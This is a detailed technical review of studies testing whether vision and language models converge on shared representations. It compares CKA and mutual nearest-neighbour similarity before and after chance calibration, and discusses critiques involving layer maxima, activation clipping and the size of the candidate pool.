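| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
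| Procrustes similarity, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| CKNNA, k = 100 | 204 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

(The "DINOv2 only" rows cover 12 language models and four vision models, because calibrating Procrustes similarity is slow. The paper lists linear CKA for this subset under its older name, the RV coefficient.)

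The pattern is the same when the threshold is the 90th or 99th percentile instead of the 95th, and when a continuous measure of text prediction replaces the ranking.

A raw correlation of 0.86 for linear CKA may be consistent with the "very weak trend" that Huh and colleagues found, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises rather than how much. A score that climbs from 0.50 to 0.52 in even steps has a correlation of 1. Differences in preprocessing could also contribute to the apparent conflict.

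The CKA trend is much weaker with a correlation of 0.45 than with 0.86, but it would be too strong to say that it disappears. The 0.45 is also imprecise, because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models. With 12 independent observations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.45 is compatible with no trend or with a moderate one. The choice of vision models also matters. In the two rows for linear CKA, the raw trend is stronger on the DINOv2 subset than on the full set, and the calibrated trend is weaker.

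The stability of mutual kNN is less impressive than it looks, because calibration shifts and rescales all scores by almost the same amounts when τ hardly varies between models, and this barely changes a correlation. Very little of the trend came from chance agreement. The result does rule out width and depth as explanations for the trend, which is what calibration is meant to test, but not other explanations, such as similarity inherited from the inputs.

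The result for debiased CKA is the hardest to explain. Debiasing sets the chance baseline for each pair of layers to zero, yet the trend was 0.65 before calibration, so chance scores that grow with width can't explain all of the raw trend. Based on the estimate in the discussion of width, searching over more layers should add very little to a debiased score. It is therefore unclear why calibrating the maximum would reduce the trend from 0.65 to zero. Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a layer maximum can itself remove a trend.

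With calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were still more similar than chance at the 5% level, by the global measure CKA as well as by mutual kNN. Most had the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow, about 0.002. The project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the remaining global signal as small but genuine. Calibration does cast doubt on whether this global similarity grows with the size of the language model.

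### Do the models agree on distances between neighbours?

Unlike mutual kNN, CKA includes inputs that are far apart and depends on how large the distances are. To separate these two differences, Gröger, Wen and Brbić calibrated RBF CKA with four kernel widths. A narrow kernel counts only inputs that are very close together, so it should test whether two models agree on short distances.

| Kernel width | Result after calibration |
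|---|---|
| 0.1 | Scores near zero, and most pairs not significantly above chance |
| 0.5 | Scores rise with capability at first, then level off and fall slightly |
| 2.0 and 5.0 | Scores significantly above chance, but the trend flattens |

Mutual kNN stayed well above chance for every k from 10 to 100. The researchers concluded that vision and language models agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are.

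The result for the narrowest kernel is weaker evidence than it seems. RBF similarity is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ is the kernel width. Two inputs five kernel widths apart have a similarity of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, while every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. If nearly all pairs of inputs are at least that far apart, both models' similarity tables are close to the identity matrix, and CKA is close to 1 even if the models represent the inputs differently. The raw scores at a width of 0.1 were near 1, so the calibrated score of zero may mean that the kernel erased almost all differences in distance.

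*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct test. It gave each neighbour that two models share less weight the more its distance differed between the models. As this penalty became stricter, alignment fell and its trend with capability flattened. This supports the distinction between neighbours and distances, although the paper disputes that the agreement is only local.

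"Local" can mean a fairly large neighbourhood here. At k = 100, each input's neighbours make up almost a tenth of the dataset, and the correlation with capability is still 0.79. But raw scores at k = 100 level off for the larger models, so most of the improvement among the best language models is in the closest neighbours.

### Video and language

Gröger, Wen and Brbić then replaced the images with 1,024 samples from a video dataset. They compared the same families of language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, which had been fine-tuned on Kinetics, a collection of clips labelled with human actions. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend as the language models became more capable. Calibrated mutual kNN rose with language model capability for the two larger video models. For the two smaller ones, alignment stayed limited however large the language model was, and the researchers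 suggest that a weak video model acts as a bottleneck.

This is useful because mutual kNN was fixed in advance as the measure this time, and the data were new. It is only a partial replication because it used the same language models.

Versions of VideoMAE without the fine-tuning aligned less with language. The paper takes this as a sign that more capable models converge more. The action labels may instead have brought the video model closer to language directly, because they are categories that people have words for. The CLIP result would fit this explanation, since CLIP lost alignment when its training moved from full captions to class labels. Comparing video models of equal ability, trained with and without labels, would help distinguish the two explanations.

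### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Based on these results, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks trained with different objectives, data and media are converging to shared *local neighbourhood relationships*. The name, after Plato's student, reflects a shift from one ideal structure behind all the models to relations among the inputs.

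The paper presents this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one but not the reverse. This reasoning holds for exact agreement but not for partial agreement, where CKA can be 0.98 while neighbour overlap is below chance, as in the five-input example. A rising CKA would not guarantee rising neighbour overlap, so the two trends need separate evidence.

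Gröger, Wen and Brbić state several limits besides the assumption that inputs are interchangeable. Similarity has no true scale to compare scores against, so they report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence and don't claim to prove it. On the project page, they add that calibration can't correct for the choice of inputs or models, and that global convergence might still exist in larger or differently constructed settings.

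### How much of the original claim is affected?

Calibration barely changes the main evidence of Huh and colleagues. Both of their central comparisons used mutual kNN at k = 10, and the vision-language trend in that measure falls from 0.85 to 0.84 after calibration. The result mainly weakens arguments that cite rising CKA or Procrustes scores as independent confirmation. Huh and colleagues relied little on such scores, and had themselves reported that CKA was unconvincing.

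It is a stronger objection to the conclusion they drew. A shared statistical model of reality, as they define it, would make all the inner products agree. If the best available global measures show no clear increase in agreement, neighbour overlap is the only part of the prediction with good support, and even a rise to 0.16 is far from a shared representation. The Aristotelian hypothesis has the same problem, because a model that shares fewer than two of ten neighbours with another could eventually reach full agreement or could level off not far above 0.16. The language models in the main comparison date from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison can't tell us whether the trend has continued.

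The data may also favour convergence. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of the hypothesis's four proposers, objects in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design. He argues that most data have features that resist translation, which is why people visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. An experiment by Huh and colleagues partly supports this. They had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and alignment was higher with longer captions. They read this as support for the hypothesis, since a fuller caption comes closer to the one-to-one match that their argument assumes. It also means that alignment scores depend as much on the captions as on the models.

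Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to the calibration result. Phillip Isola, their senior researcher, told Quanta Magazine in January 2026 that the issue was far from settled, and that he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. By that standard, the surviving trend in mutual kNN matters more than the weakened one in CKA. But under the group's idealised argument, both measures should rise, so the difference still needs an explanation, unless the correction produced it.

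## Can the correction itself remove a real trend?

After calibration, larger language models still shared more neighbours with vision models, but CKA scores rose much less clearly with model size. In a preprint from October 2026, Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can create this contrast. They agree that CKA has a chance baseline, but they object to calibrating the maximum score across layers, because the threshold can then come from layers that had nothing to do with that score.

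### A threshold from other layers

Calibrating a layer maximum involves searching for the highest-scoring pair of layers on correctly paired inputs to get the score, then on shuffled inputs to set the threshold. On shuffled inputs, each pair of layers scores about its own chance baseline, so the highest score nearly always comes from the pair with the largest baseline. For CKA, that is the pair with the largest effective dimensions, which may be far from the pair that scored highest on correctly paired inputs.

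Suppose we compare a small and a large language model with the same vision model. The late layers of both language models share some structure with the vision model. The early layers share almost none, but their variance is spread over many directions, especially in the large model.

| Language model | Layers | Raw CKA | Threshold for these layers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Late | 0.30 | 0.10 |
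| Small | Early | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Large | Late | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Large | Early | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The late layers supply both maxima, 0.30 and 0.40. The early layers supply both thresholds, 0.20 and 0.35. The calibrated scores are therefore

small model: (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125

large model: (0.40 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.077

The score falls even though the late layers become more similar to the vision model and their own chance level stays the same. If the late layers were measured against their own threshold, their score would rise from 0.22 to 0.33.

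A calibrated score equals 1 − (1 − score) / (1 − τ), so it falls whenever 1 − τ shrinks by a larger proportion than 1 − score. Here 1 − score shrinks by 14% and 1 − τ by 19%. The two calibrated scores would be equal if the large model's threshold τ were 0.314, and any higher threshold makes the large model's calibrated score lower than the other model's.

This can't happen to mutual kNN in the same way, because its baseline is the same for every pair of layers in every model. Nor can it happen to debiased CKA, whose baseline is always zero. Shi and colleagues prove that if two pairs of models have the same largest baseline, calibration can't reverse their order unless their scores are very close. So the neighbour trend could survive calibration while the CKA trend vanished, even if both kinds of similarity had grown.

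You et al. have since applied the same calibration of layer maxima to all their measures. Most of these measures count shared neighbours or shared links between inputs. The chance level of such counts depends mainly on the number of inputs, so the problem should be small for them.

### Four families of language models

Shi and colleagues tested the argument on the 17 vision Transformers and 1,024 Wikipedia image-caption pairs used in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They used 500 shuffles per comparison. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the layer maximum and language-model size. The size trends below are averages over the 17 vision models, before and after calibration.

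| Family | Sizes | Linear CKA | Mutual kNN | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5, from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 → −0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3, from 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 → −0.85 | 0.41 → 0.38 | −0.38 → −0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3, from 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 → 0.18 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.38 → 0.44 |
| Pythia | 7, from 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

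Calibration removed the CKA trend in BLOOMZ, reversed it in LLaMA-1, weakened it greatly in OpenLLaMA and left it almost unchanged in Pythia. It changed the other two measures by at most 0.06.

In all four families, the threshold was just above the largest chance baseline. In BLOOMZ, the gap was 0.0017 to 0.0028. The number of layers hardly mattered. Across 136 model pairs, searching over all layers raised the average shuffled CKA by only 0.00006 above that of the single layer pair with the highest baseline.

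The families differ in how much the scores rose compared with the thresholds. From the smallest to the largest BLOOMZ model, the score and the threshold both rose by 0.048. In LLaMA-1, the score rose by 0.014 and the threshold by 0.033, and in OpenLLaMA the score rose by 0.016 and the threshold by 0.022. In Pythia, each doubling of model size added 0.024 to the score but only 0.0063 to the threshold.

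### Was the lost trend real?

Removing the trend is a mistake only if the larger models really were more similar to the vision models, which the proof doesn't address. If the chance level of the winning layers also rises with size, then part of the raw rise is chance agreement, and a correction ought to remove it. To tell whether this happened, we need to know where each family's threshold came from.

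For every BLOOMZ size but one, the largest baseline came from the first two layers of the language model, whereas the winning layers were mostly near the end. The largest effective dimension rose from 134 in the smallest model to between 242 and 249 in models of 1.7 billion parameters and above. The threshold for the maximum rose from 0.135 to 0.184, while the winning layers' own threshold stayed between 0.107 and 0.121. When Shi and colleagues subtracted the winning layers' own threshold instead, the trend was 0.76.

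The differences are small, however. Going by the averages, the calibrated score rises from about 0.23 to 0.25 with the threshold for the maximum, and would rise by between 0.04 and 0.07 with the winning layers' own threshold. The rank correlations of −0.02 and 0.76 make the disagreement look much bigger.

In LLaMA-1, by contrast, the largest baseline was between 80% and 88% of the way through the network, in the same region as the winning layers. In the largest model, the winning layers' own threshold was only 0.004 below the threshold for the maximum. Subtracting their own threshold still gave a trend of −0.91, because their chance level had risen faster than their score. Calibration therefore seems to have worked as intended in this case.

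Two other ways of correcting the maximum support this reading. One calibrates each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. This no longer controls false positives, but it prevents one pair's baseline from affecting another pair's score. The other uses debiased CKA, which needs no threshold. The last two columns show CKA calibrated at a fixed layer of both models, without searching for the maximum.

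| Family | Calibrated maximum | Each pair calibrated first | Maximum of debiased CKA | Calibrated CKA, middle layer | Calibrated CKA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | −0.85 | −0.88 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

BLOOMZ is the only case where the two alternatives restore a strong trend that the calibrated maximum had lost, so the mismatch between layers explains one of the three losses well. In LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, the raw maximum was probably unreliable to begin with.

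The fixed-layer results are better evidence that similarity grows with model size. Calibrated CKA rises with size in every family, both halfway through the models and at their last layers. At the middle layer of LLaMA-1, raw CKA went from 0.184 to 0.227 between 7 and 13 billion parameters while the threshold went from 0.052 to 0.067, so the calibrated score rose from about 0.14 to 0.17. LLaMA-1's middle and last layers became more similar to the vision models, although its best-matching layers did not. The maximum over layers doesn't reflect increases in layers that stay below it.

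The number of neurons doesn't explain the fixed-layer trend either. In a test on BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues reduced every model to 128 principal components. The trend in CKA above chance stayed the same at the middle layer and fell by only 0.07 at the last layer.

### What the researchers predicted

Shi and colleagues preregistered many of their analyses, recording their predictions and decision rules before running them. They derived the threshold argument only after seeing the BLOOMZ result, so BLOOMZ can't count as a test of it. For the other families, they measured the effective dimension of each layer in each new model, used it to forecast the thresholds, and recorded their predictions before comparing any of these models with a vision model.

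| Family | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | Calibration lowers the CKA trend by at least 0.10 | Held |
| LLaMA-1 | Calibrated CKA at fixed layers keeps the sign of its trend | Held |
| LLaMA-1 | Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum keeps the sign | Failed: 0.68 became −0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | Calibrating each pair first does not raise the trend | Held |
| Pythia | Calibration lowers the CKA trend by at least 0.10, consistently across sizes | Not confirmed: it fell by 0.034 |

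The Pythia prediction, which failed, was the only confirmatory test of a lost trend, and three secondary tests that depended on it were not run. The failure doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a loss only when the threshold rises faster than the score. It shows that measurements of single models can forecast the threshold but not whether the trend will remain after the correction, since that also depends on how fast the raw score rises.

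The failed LLaMA-1 prediction is more informative, because giving each pair its own threshold should have undone the reversal if a mismatch between layers had caused it.

Some of the successful predictions are weaker evidence than their counts suggest. Combined with the raw scores, the forecast thresholds gave a prediction of which of two language models would score higher after calibration in 30 of 34 OpenLLaMA comparisons and 352 of 357 Pythia comparisons, and every prediction was correct. But once the raw scores are known and the thresholds are accurate, the order follows almost by arithmetic. The LLaMA-1 thresholds had the predicted order in 51 of 51 comparisons, but changing the vision model multiplies all the predicted baselines by the same factor, so these are really the same three comparisons repeated for 17 vision models.

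LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each. Three models can be ordered in six ways, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of 1/6. Size, depth and width grow together in both families, and the largest LLaMA-1 model was trained on more text than the smallest. This makes it hard to tell which change produced a trend.

The trends also don't show how small some of the changes are. In OpenLLaMA, subtracting the average shuffled score gives a trend of −0.59, while calibration gives 0.18. This baseline grew only slightly faster than the score, but it did so for all 17 vision models. Dividing by 1 − τ, as calibration does, was enough to make the trend positive.

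I would give Pythia the most weight because its seven sizes were all trained on the same data in the same order, and depth doesn't always increase with size (the 410-million-parameter model has 24 blocks and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16). Its calibrated trend of 0.89 has a p-value of 0.004. This is decent evidence that global similarity can grow with model size after correcting for chance, although the models are all below 7 billion parameters and the result depends on how the researchers prepared the activations.

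### Preprocessing can reverse the trend

Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each representation to unit length, and later studies copied this step. In a preregistered secondary analysis, Shi and colleagues scaled the representations without clipping. This reversed the trends in both CKA and mutual kNN at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models. All values below are scores minus the average shuffled score.

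| Middle layer of BLOOMZ | Clipped, then scaled | Scaled only |
|---|---|---|
| CKA trend | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Mutual kNN trend | 0.84 | −0.92 |
| CKA above chance, range over sizes | 0.113 to 0.130 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| Mutual kNN above chance, range over sizes | 0.034 to 0.041 | 0.018 to 0.024 |

Without clipping, CKA fell at every step up in size for all 17 vision models. This comparison didn't search over layers, so taking the maximum over layers can't have caused the drop. Mutual kNN is also vulnerable to this problem, although calibration hardly affects it.

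A likely explanation is that a few neurons in a Transformer produce very large activations. Clipping limits their influence, but scaling a vector to unit length keeps the proportions between its entries, so without clipping those neurons still dominate every inner product and distance, much as the dominant images did in wide ResNets. If they encode little that a vision model also encodes, the measured similarity will be low, and it could fall with model size if their activations become more extreme in larger models.

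The layer maximum of CKA also depends on clipping:

| Family | Raw trend, clipped | Raw trend, scaled only | Calibrated trend, clipped | Calibrated trend, scaled only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | 0.43 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.56 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | −0.26 | 0.18 | −0.62 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.89 | −0.06 |

(The last BLOOMZ value keeps negative calibrated scores instead of setting them to zero.)

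The trend for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is negative before calibration. Pythia, the family that had kept its trend after calibration, now loses it, though this result depends heavily on the largest model.

There is a good argument for clipping if a handful of neurons determine nearly the whole score, because the score then reflects little of how the model relates most captions to each other. But clipping also changes the representation that the network uses, and the 95th percentile is an arbitrary threshold. The reversal in mutual kNN comes from the middle layer of one model family, with p-values not corrected for the number of tests, so it doesn't overturn the neighbour trend in layer maxima. But it does mean that a size trend at a fixed layer needs to be checked with both kinds of preprocessing.

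### Two questions, two corrections

The argument for calibrating the maximum is that it controls false positives for the score researchers report, which a threshold calibrated only for the highest-scoring pair of layers would not do. To test whether two models have anything in common at any layer, researchers have to derive the threshold from the same search over layers that produced the score.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also states that calibrated scores need not keep the order of raw scores. This is intentional, because a correction that always preserved the order could never remove a rise caused by growing baselines. Such rises seem to occur in practice, judging by LLaMA-1.

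The case against is that controlling false positives doesn't establish whether one pair of models is more alike than another, which is what a size trend is about. In the made-up example, both models exceed their thresholds, so both similarities count as real, but their order is wrong. The threshold for a maximum marks how high the best chance score can get, not how much of the winning score is due to chance. A difference between two calibrated maxima can therefore reflect a change in layers that were never part of either score.

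Each argument is right about the question it addresses. This objection doesn't affect the finding that all 204 pairs of vision and language models are more similar than chance. It does affect the weaker CKA trend across those pairs, which needs support from fixed layers or from a measure whose baseline doesn't vary.

### What the argument leaves unexplained

The explanation would be more convincing if Shi and colleagues had reproduced the original loss. They also computed the correlation used in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which pools all pairs and compares their scores with the language model's capability rank.

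| Measure | Original study, 204 pairs | Shi and colleagues, 187 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| Mutual kNN | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 → −0.01 | 0.37 → 0.36 |

In the original study, calibration lowered the correlation for CKA by 0.40 more than for mutual kNN. In the new study, it lowered it by 0.10 more, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.24, so it is unclear whether the two drops differ. The raw CKA correlations in the two studies are far apart, at 0.86 and 0.50, although the calibrated ones are close. The new sample lacks the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but one missing language model seems unlikely to explain the gap in the raw correlations.

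The argument also does not explain why the debiased CKA trend disappeared in the original study, because that measure's baseline does not grow. Both groups used the same estimator, and Shi and colleagues checked their implementation against the original code. They do not identify why the results differ.

One of their own results also suggests that the contrast between neighbours and distances does not come only from taking the maximum over layers. They ranked the *vision* models by size and compared only the last layers, with no search over layers, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Mutual kNN rose with size (trend 0.71), but CKA did not (trend −0.04). The baselines of the vision layers may have grown faster than their scores, but Shi and colleagues have not tested this.

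## What does agreement on nearest neighbours show?

The rise in shared neighbours between vision and language models has held up better after calibration than the rise in CKA. But we can't tell from an overlap of 0.16 what kind of similarity the models agree on. If a test set contains only a handful of photographs of lighthouses, two models that both recognise lighthouses will have many of the same neighbours for each one, even if they rank the lighthouses differently by similarity. With more lighthouses in the test set, this difference would lower the overlap.

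### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for each query's neighbours in much larger pools, of up to a million Wikipedia pairs and up to 15 million pairs from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. They used DINOv2-base as the vision model and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA as the language model. One co-author, Alexei Efros, had earlier criticised the original Wikipedia pairs as too closely matched.

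| Neighbours per query | Mutual kNN, 1,024 pairs | Mutual kNN, 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

When k was one hundredth of the pool instead, the overlap stayed fairly stable. For a pool of a million, this means comparing 10,000 neighbours per query.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance baseline, which is 10 divided by 15 million. But this ratio could be misleading, because most of the few matches that remained in the larger pools were near-duplicates that any two competent models would agree on, such as two crops of one photograph a few pixels apart. Koepke and colleagues had removed duplicates from these pools, but their filter missed these.

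### Why a fixed k becomes a stricter test

The ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a pool of 1,024, but less than a millionth of a pool of 15 million. As the pool grows, each query's nearest neighbours get closer. When the pool grew from 1,024 to a million Wikipedia pairs, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA and from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2.

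One query caption described the lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog. In the small pool, OpenLLaMA's nearest neighbours for it included a Welsh beach and a Swiss mountain. In the pool of a million, they were other places on the island and other lighthouses. Another caption described the back of a Volvo S80 photographed in Warwick. Its nearest neighbour among a million captions described the front of an S80 in the same town. For a vision model, the nearest image might be a different car seen from behind. Both matches are sensible, but mutual kNN counts them as a disagreement.

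A made-up example shows how much the pool can matter. Suppose two models sort inputs into the same 100 equal-sized categories and always place members of a category closer together than members of different categories. Within each category, the two models' arrangements are random and unrelated.

| Inputs | Others in the same category | Mutual kNN, k = 10 | Mutual kNN, k = inputs / 100 | Chance baseline, k = 10 |
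|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,999 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00001 |

The models are the same in every row. With 1,000 inputs, nine of the ten neighbours are the rest of the category, so the models seem to agree almost perfectly. With a million inputs, each model's ten neighbours come from 9,999 equally good candidates, so the models rarely have any neighbours in common. The stable score in the fourth column shows only that the models share categories.

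This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because two models could share neighbourhoods of 10 to 100 inputs out of 1,024 just by agreeing on fairly broad categories.

### Is the fall just a change of scale?

If mutual kNN fell for every pair of models as the pool grew, the collapse would be little evidence about vision and language in particular. Koepke and colleagues therefore compared models of the same medium in pools of up to a million Wikipedia pairs. At k = 1, the overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. These comparisons are easy because each pair comes from one family. A later revision of the paper adds a harder one, between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder. None of the same-medium overlaps fell by more than half, while the overlap between vision and language fell by a factor of about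 50.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in the score is at least partly due to a change of scale. They prove that the expected loss of overlap depends on how many inputs the second model moves across the boundary between an input's k nearest neighbours and the rest. When inputs are added and k stays fixed, this boundary moves inwards, so the score depends on how the models treat shorter distances. Two models can therefore agree at one scale and disagree at the other, and both scores can be correct.

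They measured the effect on nested sets of images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. As the sets grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The slope in the table below is the exponent of the relation between overlap and set size.

| Pair of models | Median slope | Change in overlap when the set doubles |
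|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, different seeds | −0.01 | −1% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| Vision and language | −0.57 | −33% |
| Chance | −1.00 | −50% |

The change of scale is the same in every row, so it can't explain why the slopes differ. Two Pythia seeds agree on short distances about as well as on long ones, but a vision model and a language model don't. The reply therefore shows that a larger dataset doesn't make alignment disappear, but it doesn't answer the main objection.

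The COCO results also suggest that vision and language models share more than broad categories, and that detecting some of this finer agreement takes larger sets of images. In the made-up example, once the categories are larger than k, the overlap falls as fast as the chance baseline and stays about 100 times as large. On COCO, the overlap fell more slowly than the baseline, so the ratio between them rose from 2.3 with 256 images to 14 with 16,384.

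Scores from sets of different sizes are comparable if k is the same fraction of each set. At matching fractions, the medians for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10, although those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues had preregistered a stronger test, in which their theory would predict overlap on new data. They did not run it because every method they tried for estimating the theory's inputs failed a preliminary check, and they present the slopes as measurements rather than as a confirmed prediction. A separate preregistered experiment, which used sentence encoders instead of the language models, confirmed that overlap for k = 10 and k = 100 is stable when k is a fixed fraction of the set.

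### Same category, different picture

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet's class labels to check whether the models find poor neighbours or good but different ones. They took one image from each of the 1,000 classes as a query and between 1 and 49 other images per class as candidates. A Gemini model wrote the captions, which averaged 981 words and so gave the language model far more visual detail than a normal caption does.

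With 49 candidates per class, DINOv2's nearest neighbour was in the right class for 46.1% of queries and OpenLLaMA's for 58.0%. Both rates rose as the pool grew. But the two models had the same nearest neighbour for only about 11% of queries. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models represent images well but organise images within a class differently.

The 11% agreement is higher than agreement on categories alone would produce. If the models always agreed on the class and then chose at random within it, they would pick the same image for 1 query in 49, or about 2%. Captions consisting only of the class name test this case in practice, since the language model can't tell the images in a class apart. With those captions, agreement fell from 42% at one candidate per class to nearly zero as the number of candidates grew. With the detailed captions, it stayed at about 11%, so the models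 do share some structure within classes, at least when a vision system has described each picture in the captions.

With detailed captions and one candidate image per class, the models chose the same image for 23.1% of queries. Both chose the right class for only 11.7%, so about half of their agreements were on an image of the wrong class. For a photograph of a bookstore, for example, both chose a library. The two models' representations seem to place the same categories close together, which in a small pool makes them choose the same image even when neither has found a good match.

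### Several captions for one picture

The standard test pairs each image with one caption, even though many other captions could describe the image well and the caption could fit many other images. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of including such alternatives with CycleReward, a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They added the alternatives one at a time to one side of the comparison, and counted a match if the two models retrieved items from the same original pair. Mutual kNN fell steadily as they added more. The April version of the paper did not settle whether alignment had really decreased or whether the measure itself caused the drop.

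The second explanation is better. Each image shares its prompt with up to 11 others, which can fill all ten places among its nearest neighbours. The language model is given that prompt only once, and the comparison excludes the query itself, so the prompt's ten nearest neighbours are all other prompts. The overlap can therefore drop to zero even if both models relate the prompts to each other in exactly the same way.

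The revision supports this with measures that use all the distances, such as CKA. Raising the number of images per prompt from 1 to 12 lowered mutual kNN at k = 10 from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA on the same representations stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. Adding captions lowered mutual kNN from 0.110 to 0.008, while CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. The many-to-many test is therefore a good reason to distrust mutual kNN on such data, but not evidence against convergence.

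### Do better language models still align better?

On the original 1,024 pairs, Koepke and colleagues reproduced the finding that stronger language models share more neighbours with DINOv2. With a million pairs and k = 10, all the language models scored close to zero and the trend largely vanished. A trend is hard to detect among scores this low, so its absence is weaker evidence than its presence would be. According to the revision, the trend returns on the same million pairs when k is 10,000. So only agreement on broad neighbourhoods clearly grows with language ability.

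They also extended the original comparison to 55 language models, including recent ones. They fitted a line relating benchmark performance to alignment in the older models, then checked how well it predicted alignment in models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the older ones, on at least one benchmark. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative R² means the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −8.6 and −3.7 in the April version and between −1.75 and −0.58 in the revision.

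Even modest errors can make R² this negative when the newer models have similar alignment scores, because the errors are then large compared with the spread of the scores. The results show that the newer models no longer follow the old trend, probably because alignment has levelled off, but they don't show that alignment has fallen. The levelling off also depends on the measure of language ability. In the revision, R² was positive for HellaSwag, a test of common sense (0.30), and for predicting Wikipedia text (0.49), so the old trend partly continued on these measures. All of these comparisons used DINOv2 as the vision model, which may itself limit how far alignment can rise.

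### How the conclusion changed

According to the April abstract, the evidence for convergence is fragile and depends on how convergence is evaluated, and the trend with language-model strength does not hold for newer models. The abstract ends with the suggestion that models of different media may learn equally rich representations of the world, "just not the same one".

The revised abstract is more specific. According to it, mutual kNN on 1,024 pairs captures only coarse structure, the trend saturates for recent models, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions produce fine-grained alignment. The abstract no longer includes the suggestion about equally rich but different representations. It now concludes that the models share coarse structure "without evidence of convergence to a shared representation", with the qualification that full convergence would arguably require fine-grained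 alignment.

This fits the experiments better, because networks can share a great deal of structure and still have a low overlap at k = 10. But the claim in the revised abstract that alignment decreases when the pairing is no longer one-to-one still goes too far, because the revision's CKA results suggest that only the neighbour score decreases.

### Local or global, neighbours or distances?

Mutual kNN and CKA differ both in scale and in whether distances count. You and colleagues separated these differences with four measures:

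| | Which inputs are connected | Which are connected, and how far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual kNN | Mutual kNN, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

A spanning tree links all n inputs with n − 1 connections, called edges, and no loops. The minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. To build it, go through all pairs of inputs from the closest to the furthest apart, and connect a pair only if no chain of earlier edges already links them. The overlap between two models is the share of edges that their trees have in common:

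spanning-tree overlap = (number of shared edges) / (n − 1)

With shuffled inputs, the expected overlap is 2/n.

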